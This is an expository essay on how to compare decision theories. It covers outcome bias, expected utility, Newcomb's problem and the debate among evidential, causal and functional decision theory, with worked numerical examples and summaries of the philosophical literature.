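# When is one decision theory better than another? Average performance, available information and unlucky outcomes

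## Good decisions and bad outcomes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. *A* decision theory is a general rule for choosing an option, given the agent's beliefs and values. Philosophers have proposed several conflicting rules. One popular way to compare them is to count a theory as better if its followers do better on average, given the information available to them.

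That is a claim about how people should choose, so a rule can be good even if hardly anybody follows it. Economists often use the same mathematics to describe how people actually choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out.

### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem starts from *options*, the things the agent can do, and *states*, the ways the world might be for all the agent knows. Each option, combined with each state, produces an *outcome*. The agent attaches a *probability* to every state and a *utility* to every outcome, a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own lights. An option's *expected utility* is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one counting in proportion to its probability:

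$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of what happens if the agent takes option $a$ in that state. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. (The rival decision theories mostly accept this much. They disagree about which probabilities belong in the formula when the choice itself has some connection with the state.)

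Average utilities are meaningful only if the utilities represent more than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of preference, we could just as well write 10 in place of 5, and then the second gamble has the higher average, 5 to 3.

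Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes are on a person's utility scale. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, and the scale gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. So asking which theory's followers do best has to mean something like comparing how one agent, with fixed values, would do under each theory.

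### A bet on a ball

A bag holds ninety red balls and ten black ones. An agent may bet that a ball drawn from the bag is red, gaining 100 if it is red and losing 50 if it is black. Refusing the bet is worth 0. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, so accepting is better on average.

The agent now touches the ball before deciding. Eight of the black balls and two of the red ones are rough, and the other ninety balls are smooth. The texture is *evidence*. *Updating* on it means replacing the *prior*, the probabilities held before the touch, with probabilities conditional on the texture. If the ball is rough, the probability that it is black rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the average payoff from accepting is now 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. If the ball is smooth, the average payoff from accepting is about 97.

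A *branch* is one of the ways things may turn out, given what was known at some earlier point, and from the point just before the touch there are four. A *policy* is a plan that assigns an act to every piece of evidence the agent might receive. Here are three of the four possible policies (the fourth, accepting only when the ball is rough, averages −2):

| Branch | Probability | Always accept | Accept only if smooth | Never accept |
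|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, red | 0.88 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| Smooth, black | 0.02 | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Rough, red | 0.02 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rough, black | 0.08 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **85** | **87** | **0** |

The best policy is to accept only if the ball is smooth, but it does not give the best result in every branch. When a smooth ball turns out to be black, the agent loses 50 by accepting, and when a rough ball turns out to be red, the agent misses a gain of 100 by refusing. These are *unlucky branches*, in which the procedure that is best on average does worse than some alternative. Together they occur 4% of the time.

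In bets like this one, an agent who makes no plan and maximises expected utility after updating always does what the best policy prescribes. Much of the later difficulty comes from problems where the agent's choice and the best policy differ.

### Why the actual result is the wrong test

In the bet without the touch, one time in ten the person who refused finishes 50 ahead of the person who accepted. If decisions were judged by their actual results, refusing would be the better decision on those occasions and the worse one on all the others, even though each person reasoned in the same way and had the same information every time. Nobody could apply this test until the ball was out of the bag. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that an outcome cannot by itself improve the decision that led to it unless the decision maker is clairvoyant.

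Outcomes still matter in two indirect ways. If a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the risk was visible beforehand. And in a run of similar decisions, each result can provide evidence about unknown probabilities, as when someone draws cards from a deck of unknown composition. Drawing with replacement from an ordinary deck provides no such evidence because the probabilities are already known. Neither applies to a one-off decision when the judge has all the information the decision maker had.

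Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test whether people judge a decision separately from its result. In the first, twenty students rated fifteen medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. Students gave the decision a mean rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect.

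In the medical cases, a reader might suspect that the physician knew something more. The third experiment instead used money and a fair roulette wheel, and subjects rated each choice from −30 to 30. A man who gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he didn't. More surprisingly, a man who took the sure $200 was rated 15.1 when subjects learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won, even though his choice and the amount he received were the same.

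The fifth experiment included a case in which the more sensible choice had the worse outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of a class on decision making to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards, with a red card winning $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, because that card suggests the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but it makes less sense after a red card. Yet when subjects read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When they read that the student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

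In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger, preregistered replication of the first experiment. Each of the 692 online participants read a single version of the bypass case. The mean rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Measured in standard deviations, the gap was 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. The sizes are hard to compare because the design changed.

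In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, seven of the eight students asked said that outcomes should not count, and one was unsure. In the replication's larger sample, only 44 people said so, and even they rated the successes higher, 1.71 to 0.96. So most people are not merely failing to apply a principle they already accept. Some may have treated the death as a clue to what the physician knew, which is legitimate when that is in doubt. But in their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told subjects that the physician knew nothing relevant that the subjects didn't know, and counted ratings only from people who said that outcomes should play no part. A gap of 2.9 points on the sixty-point scale remained. It is small, but it is in the predicted direction, and no inference about hidden information justifies it.

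### Why "most often best" is the wrong test too

Nine times in ten, accepting the bet on the ball turns out better than refusing it. This suggests a simpler standard, without averages, by which the better option is the one that most often turns out best.

A case from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), quoted in full by Mason (2013) in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, rules this out. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very likely relieve the condition without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. Jackson gave no figures, so suppose that a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death 0, and that drug A is certain to bring partial relief.

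| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Drug A is never the best drug, while B and C are each best half the time. A doctor who chose whichever drug is most often best would therefore pick between B and C at random, with an even chance of curing or killing the patient, and would never consider A, the drug any sane doctor would prescribe. This rule ignores how far each drug falls short when it isn't the best. A falls short by 10 in either case, while a wrong guess between B and C falls short by 90. Even these numbers understate how bad the gamble is, since they put death only nine times as far below partial relief as a complete cure is above it.

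By the definition given earlier, both of Jill's branches are unlucky. She prescribes A knowing that another drug would do better, but not which one. So the fact that some alternative would have beaten a choice is no sign that the choice was a mistake, even when the chooser knows this in advance.

### Two senses of "ought"

Suppose that B was in fact the cure. *Objectivists* about moral rightness say that Jill ought to have prescribed it, because they think the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences. *Prospectivists* disagree, because they think the right act is the one it would be rational to choose given what the agent can know, usually the one with the highest expected utility. Mason illustrates the split with a driver who speeds through a junction late at night, unable to tell whether another car is coming. Objectivists think the fact that no car is coming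 bears directly on whether speeding through was permissible, while prospectivists think it doesn't.

"Subjective ought" is often used both for what an agent ought to do given her beliefs and for what she ought to do given her evidence. Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* separates the two with a variant of the drug case. Drug A would in fact be best for the patient, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her favours C. Someone could tell her that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C. Zimmerman imagines her replying that this doesn't help, because she wants to know which "ought" to act on.

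Not everyone accepts that the information-relative "ought" takes priority over the objective one. Mason reports that Fred Feldman, considering a case like Jackson's, still holds that the right act is whichever is objectively best. Mason sides with the prospectivists, but she concedes that the example alone doesn't refute him. She also thinks the objective sense is useful. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may well say that B would have been the right one, and do better next time.

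We can rank decision theories without settling much of this dispute. A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and values as its input, and Jill can't carry out the rule "prescribe whichever drug is really the cure". But basing advice on the agent's information doesn't always make it usable. Mason discusses an example from Holly Smith, in which a doctor knows the worst that each of three treatments could do but none of the probabilities, and a colleague tells him that the treatment with the mildest worst case is not the prospectively best one. He is now in roughly Jill's position, except that he can't identify the prospectively best treatment rather than the actual cure. A theory also has to specify whose beliefs to use. An agent's actual beliefs could be crazy, as Mason notes, and a fully rational agent would never have got into many of the situations that real people face.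 She settles on what a *reasonable* agent would believe in the circumstances.

### What the standard leaves open

These cases do not refute the standard "best on average, given the information available", but it is not yet precise. The agent's choice had no connection with the colour of the ball, but if someone has predicted the choice and arranged the payoffs to match, it is unclear which probabilities the average should use. It is also unclear whether to score a single act or the whole procedure that produced it, and which problems to use, since a theory that does well on one set of problems may do badly on another.

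What it means to call one decision theory better than another also depends on when the average is taken. It can be taken before or after the agent touches the ball, and an average taken before requires specifying how much she already knows at that point. The timing matters most when the agent can see, *before acting*, that a policy with the best average is about to give her a bad result. Her complaint isn't outcome bias, because she knows the result in time to use it, unlike Baron and Hershey's physicians, who learned it too late. The meaning of "better" also depends on whether an average is the right way to sum up good and bad outcomes, which one might doubt.

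## Newcomb's problem and the choice of probabilities

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in the average when an agent's choice is correlated with the state of the world, which it wasn't in the bet on the ball. They mostly debate this using *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb.

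An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a *predictor* forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if he forecast two-boxing. He is right 99% of the time, and she knows all of this. She wants as much money as possible and nothing else.

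| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already either in the opaque box or not, and in either case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice in advance and can follow it even if she has no such friend. Unlike this agent, Jill, the physician with three drugs, didn't know what an informed colleague would pick, so she had to fall back on averages.

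The argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000.

Neither argument has won. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and about 31% towards one-boxing.

### Three ways to imagine a different act

The formula for expected utility in the previous section gave each state the same probability whichever option the agent took. That can go badly wrong. Schwarz's textbook describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that she will have more fun in both cases if she doesn't study. She has forgotten that studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose that chance is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Suppose also that passing is worth 1 with studying and 5 without, and failing −8 with studying and −2 without.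 Then studying averages 0.1 and not studying averages −0.6. To get this right, the formula needs the probability of each state *if* the agent takes the option:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \text{ if } a)\,u(a,s)$$

Studying both causes passing and is evidence of it, so decision theories give the student the same recommendation. Their recommendations differ when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause, because the theories use different meanings of "if".

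| Theory | Expected utility of act $a$ | Held fixed when the agent imagines a different act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | $\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s)$ | Only what she has already observed |
| Causal (CDT) | $\sum_s P(s \mid do(a))\,u(a,s)$ | Everything her act doesn't cause |
| Functional (FDT) | $\sum_s P(s \mid do(f = a))\,u(a,s)$ | Everything that doesn't depend on the output of her decision function |

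*Evidential decision theory* uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each state would be if she learned that she had done the act. This can change her probability for anything correlated with the act, including past events.

*Causal decision theory* breaks some of those correlations. The notation *do*(*a*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the agent changes the act in her model of the world, recomputes whatever the act causes, and leaves the rest unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several other formulations. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent *were* to perform the act. David Lewis instead averaged over complete hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does, and gave each hypothesis the same probability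 whatever the act. In Newcomb's problem, these versions agree that the chance that the box is full is the same for both acts, because the predictor made his forecast yesterday.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third reading. They treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function from her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. In the table, *f* stands for the output of that function on her current inputs. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect computing her decision function, so when she imagines the function returning "both boxes", she must also imagine that the predictor forecast it.

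Functional decision theory has an unsolved technical problem that the other two theories don't. A function that returns "one box" on some input does so by logical necessity, so an agent considering the alternative has to reason about what would follow if the function returned something else on that input, which is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares take as given what depends on the function, and say that working this out from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

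EDT and FDT both favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they differ in the *smoking lesion* case, where a single underlying condition makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In the version in Schwarz's textbook, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. With conditional probabilities, smoking has an average utility of −7 and abstaining has an average of −2, so EDT favours abstaining. With causal probabilities, smoking is better by 1 whatever her chance of cancer, so CDT favours smoking. FDT also favours smoking, because a lesion doesn't model anybody's decision function, so the agent holds her chance of cancer fixed.

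The three theories otherwise work in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares quote James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, who says that causal and evidential theorists value prospects in the same way once they have fixed the perspective from which to judge an act. The two groups disagree about which perspective to use.

### The averages in Newcomb's problem

With conditional probabilities and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages in dollars are:

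$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

FDT gives the same two figures, although it reaches them by a different route. CDT uses a single probability, *p*, that the box is full:

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of *p*. By this calculation, an agent should two-box whether they are almost sure that the box is full or almost sure that it is empty.

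The predictor doesn't have to be anywhere near 99% accurate for the two calculations to disagree. Suppose he is right with probability *q*, whichever choice the agent makes. Conditional probabilities favour one box when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q > 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-q) + 1{,}000\,q$$

which simplifies to 2,000,000*q* > 1,001,000, or *q* > 0.5005. So a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is the break-even point, with both options averaging $500,500, and one who does any better tips EDT towards one box. The threshold is so low because the sure $1,000 is only a thousandth of the possible million. With $100,000 in the transparent box, it would rise to 55%. Nor does the predictor need to be equally good with both kinds of people. All that matters is that the box is more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by a margin of more than 0.001.

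EDT doesn't favour taking one box for every agent, though. Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and of the forecast. Once she knows what they are, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and EDT then favours taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent who is already certain she will two-box can't condition on one-boxing, because she gives it probability zero. The argument below concerns standard EDT, applied to an agent who still learns something from her choice.

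### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument against CDT is a taunt that Lewis reported in 1981: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Suppose there are 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

| | 1,000 one-boxers | 1,000 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Box empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |
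| **Average** | **$990,000** | **$11,000** |

Everyone can predict the results in the bottom row before the game starts. If a theory's followers want only money and predictably end up poorer, it seems odd to call that theory the correct account of how to get what one wants.

The usual causal reply, which Lewis and Joyce both endorsed, comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), who claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. One-boxers are rich because they mostly found a full box, and anyone with a full box could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Two-boxers mostly found an empty box, so they could have had at most $1,000. In the table, the causal theorist compares people within a row, where two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. Schwarz's textbook compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people in economy, though nobody gets rich by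 flying business class.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, generalises this reply into an account of when wealth is a sign of rationality. In his case *Bluecomb*, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. If the blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers will be far richer, but only because of their eye colour. Each of them would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, and fills the opaque box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. On his view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains it in Bluecomb.

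Wells still argues that average winnings are evidence about rationality, but only between people who had equal opportunities. In another of his cases, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000 on average. Here the richer people are choosing better, because the coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque.

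This is a good principle, but the comparison with Bluecomb doesn't settle how to apply it. People know the colour of their own eyes, so an agent in Bluecomb learns nothing about the million from her choice, and Wells himself notes that EDT favours taking both boxes there. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is excellent evidence about it. An evidential decision theorist can therefore accept everything Wells says about eye colour and still take one box. To rule that out, Wells has to count anything outside the agent's causal control as part of her "opportunity", and evidential theorists don't have to agree to that.

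Yudkowsky and Soares reject the reply more directly. They point out that the predictor responds only to what people will decide, not to how they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. A causal theorist can agree that it is better to be predictably a one-boxer, but she denies that a person standing in front of the boxes can make herself one by leaving $1,000 behind.

Adam Bales, who has also defended CDT against the taunt, concludes that the argument ends in deadlock. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer decides that rational people can be recognised by the wealth they *create* in the long run, not by the wealth they have. She thereby concedes that rationality and riches are linked, but the link holds only if she adopts a new causal theory in place of the familiar ones.

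### Can EDT's followers end up poorer?

Lewis looked for a case in which causal theorists could direct the same taunt at evidential theorists, and concluded that there couldn't be one. According to Wells, he reasoned that if an evidential theorist is certain that some choice goes with a rich reward, EDT will favour that choice.

In *No Regrets* (2007), Frank Arntzenius argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that EDT breaks this rule while standard CDT doesn't. In his example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and the agent must bet on one of the teams before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win.

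If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet would pay $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet would cost her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So EDT favours the Red Sox either way, although they usually lose. According to Arntzenius, followers of CDT ignore the announcement, because by itself it gives no information about which team will win, and they bet on the Yankees. The results over 100 games are as follows.

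| | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| Hears "you will win" | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, +$2 each |
| Hears "you will lose" | 10 games, −$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each |
| **Average per game** | **+$0.70** | **−$0.70** |

Ahmed and Price (2010) reply in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* that the example is subtly incoherent. As Wells explains it, the argument uses two states of information at once. Before the announcement, the agent expects the Yankees bet to do better, but EDT doesn't favour the Red Sox bet then. After the announcement, EDT does favour it, but by then she has good reason to expect it to do better. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and the others get $1. Among people who have heard that they will lose, the Red Sox bettors also come out $1 ahead.

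An evidential theorist can give this reply consistently, even though it involves comparing people within each row, and two-boxers did better within the rows of the Newcomb table. The rule in both cases is to compare people who have the same information when they choose. The person placing the bet has heard the announcement, but the person facing the boxes hasn't seen inside. Causal theorists also have a consistent rule, which is to compare people whose circumstances are the same in every respect that their choice can't affect.

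The other half of Arntzenius's claim is weaker than it looks. Wells shows that a follower of CDT who can foresee her own choices doesn't reliably bet on the Yankees. After hearing that she will lose her bet, she should prefer the Yankees only if she thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But if she expects to bet on the Yankees and knows that her bet will lose, she should expect the Yankees to lose.

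Wells builds a better case out of his coin toss. As before, a fair coin toss determines whether the box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy. If the box contains the cheque and he forecasts that she will take it for free, he turns a light on. If it contains the bill and he forecasts that she will buy, he leaves the light off. In the two remaining cases, he tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the light on. The agent sees whether the light is on before she chooses, unless she pays $2,000 not to look.

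Buying looks absurd, since it means handing over $3,000 for a box she could have for nothing. But if the predictor is never wrong, these are the averages by conditional probabilities:

| What the agent knows | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing yet | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

When the light is on, for example, buying is a sign that the predictor forecast it, and he would have turned the light on after that forecast only if the box held the cheque. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the bill. So EDT favours buying whichever way the light turns out, even though it favours taking the box for free before she looks. (The averages are compatible because buyers see the light on only a quarter of the time, and people who take the box for free see it on three quarters of the time.)

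A follower of EDT who understands this about herself pays the $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin has the same odds for both agents, so the EDT follower's worse result can't be explained by worse opportunities.

Defenders of EDT can object that its follower loses money only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't commit either, yet does better. That seems to be the right answer about the gap between them, but doing better in one case is only weak support for a theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, gives another case with more than one stage in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He also warns that for almost any two theories,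 each does better on average than the other in some cases.

### Is there a neutral score?

In his blog post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld doubts that comparisons like these can settle anything. He writes that there is no agreed way to tell which of two theories does better, even on a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure of performance is about as hard as choosing a decision theory, because each plausible measure corresponds to a plausible theory.

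In Newcomb's problem, which option has the higher average return depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Conditional probabilities give one-boxing an average of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Scoring choices this way always favours the act that EDT recommends, because EDT is the rule of maximising that score. Causal probabilities put two-boxing $1,000 ahead, and scoring by them always favours CDT. Wells makes a similar complaint about one version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Its premise is that the rational option is the one with the highest expected return, but that return is calculated with conditional probabilities, so the premise presupposes what the argument was supposed to prove.

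Instead of calculating expectations, we could let thousands of people play for real and count their winnings, but the result would depend on how their choices were made. The count is neutral in the sense that nobody disputes what would happen in each case. If the predictor fills the boxes and people then choose as they please, the one-boxers will go home far richer. Suppose instead that, after the boxes are filled, a coin decides whether each person takes one box or both. The coin has no connection with what is in the boxes, so both groups will find about the same share of full ones, and the two-boxers will be $1,000 better off on average.

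A medical researcher would trust the second trial, because random assignment shows what a treatment causes. An evidential theorist would reply that people who obey a coin aren't making the choice that the predictor forecast, so the second trial is no longer Newcomb's problem. The two camps can agree on how much each group won, but they still have their original disagreement about which groups to compare.

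So Oesterheld is right about Newcomb's problem itself. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* makes the more radical claim that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and compares the dispute to arguments about the best programming language. Oesterheld's point doesn't establish that claim, for two reasons.

The scores often agree. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that all three theories give the same expected utilities when an act correlates only with things it causes. In Wells's plain coin toss, for example, paying $3,000 for the free box is a mistake by every score.

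More importantly, a theory can do badly by its own measure. In the version with the light, the coin makes the cheque 50% likely whatever the agent is going to do, so the conditional and causal averages are identical before she looks. On both averages, paying the fee and taking the box for free is worth −$1,000, and keeping the fee and taking the box for free is worth +$1,000. A follower of EDT does the first, and can see at the outset that it is worse by the measure she accepts. Wells notes that EDT would recommend that she make sure of following CDT in this problem if she could. CDT faces a similar objection, since its followers would commit to taking one box if they could do so before the predictor made his forecast.

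An evidential theorist might reply that each choice should be scored at the moment she makes it. By that standard, she never does anything wrong. She pays the fee because she correctly expects that she would otherwise buy the box, and if she did see the light, buying would have the higher conditional average. To criticise her, we have to score her two decisions together, as a single strategy.

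## Scoring acts or scoring whole decision procedures

As in the case of the light, a theory can score differently depending on whether we judge its followers' acts one at a time or their whole way of deciding. The difference is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes.

### Newcomb's problem with visible boxes

Before she chooses, the agent sees $1,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in a second box. As before, she can take both boxes or only the second.

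Her choice may now depend on what she sees, which depends on the forecast, so we have to specify which choice the predictor forecasts. If someone would leave the $1,000 when the other box is full but take it when that box is empty, any forecast about her comes true, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't settle what she will find. If someone has the opposite habit, every forecast about her is false. We can avoid both puzzles by supposing that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *if she saw the million*, and puts the million there only if he forecasts that she would leave the $1,000. He is right about 99% of the people who would leave it and 99% of those who would take it.

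The acts are easy to score. If the agent sees the million, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 gives her $1,000,000. If she sees an empty box, taking both gives her $1,000 and leaving the $1,000 gives her nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 either way. CDT recommends taking both, and so does EDT, because once she has seen the contents, her choice is no further evidence about them.

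The policies score very differently.

| Policy | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 only if the other box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both only if the other box is full | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

An agent who picks the better act every time is following the third policy, and she averages $979,010 less than she would under the best policy. Causal theorists can accept every figure in the table, since an agent who adopts a policy before the forecast causes the predictor to expect it. The two camps disagreed about which probabilities to use in the original problem, but that choice makes no difference once the agent can see the money, and the remaining question is whether to score her act or her policy.

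### Greene's experiments

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the choice between scoring acts and scoring whole decision procedures is behind much of the dispute about Newcomb's problem. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who changes one thing (the independent variable) and measures its effect on another (the dependent variable) while controlling for everything else. On this approach, a decision theorist does the same in a thought experiment, where the dependent variable is how well things go by the agent's values. Most theorists instead start from axioms that seem reasonable and derive a rule from them.

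Greene borrows this attitude from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. In practice, most people say heads. If four in five do, a player who says heads wins 80% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such games is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

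In Newcomb's problem there are several experiments to choose from.

| What the experimenter varies | What the experimenter controls for | Best when the box is opaque | Best when both boxes are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | Take one | Take one |

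CDT's followers want to know the result of the first experiment, and EDT's followers want to know the result of the second. The trial described earlier, in which a coin determines people's choices after the boxes are filled, is a version of the first. The third experiment assigns each person a theory before the forecast, lets the predictor make his forecast and fill the boxes, and then counts the money. On Greene's view, anyone who would leave the $1,000 behind while looking at the million is thinking of this experiment. Such a person can still believe that only causal effects matter, but she is asking about the effects of having a theory, while CDT's followers are asking about the effects of an act.

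Each experiment must start early enough to include all the effects of its variable. An act has effects only from the moment the agent can perform it, and a theory only from the moment she can adopt it. This puts an odd limit on Greene's method. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have caused it, and the experiment then measures the effects of whatever produced her. Greene says we can learn nothing about her rationality from such cases. FDT has no such limit, because its verdicts are based on what depends on the output of her decision function, no matter when the predictor modelled it.

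#### The agent's viewpoint

Jill, the physician with three drugs, ought to choose by what she knows, and a decision theory likewise has to base its recommendations on what the agent knows. But an experiment measures what actually happens, and the agent may be wrong about that. Greene calls this the largest obstacle to his approach.

His solution is the *experimental resolution*, a fully specified situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. The test has three steps:

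1. Describe the agent's viewpoint in as much detail as the decision requires, including her probabilities and her beliefs about what causes what.
2. Specify a situation that matches the description, so that mistaken beliefs have no influence on the result. If she gives an event a probability of 99%, its objective chance is 99%.
3. Work out the average result for each act, or for each decision theory, in that situation.

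As Greene points out, philosophers were already doing something like this. Nozick originally says only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. That doesn't establish who gets rich, since the predictor could be a fraud. People who say that one-boxers end up richer are assuming, without stating it, that her confidence is justified.

The smoking lesion illustrates the second step. The agent, Susan, believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. So in the resolution, some process unconnected with either gives the lesion to a certain percentage of people. Whether we vary Susan's act or her theory, the only change is in how much she enjoys smoking, so both experiments support smoking.

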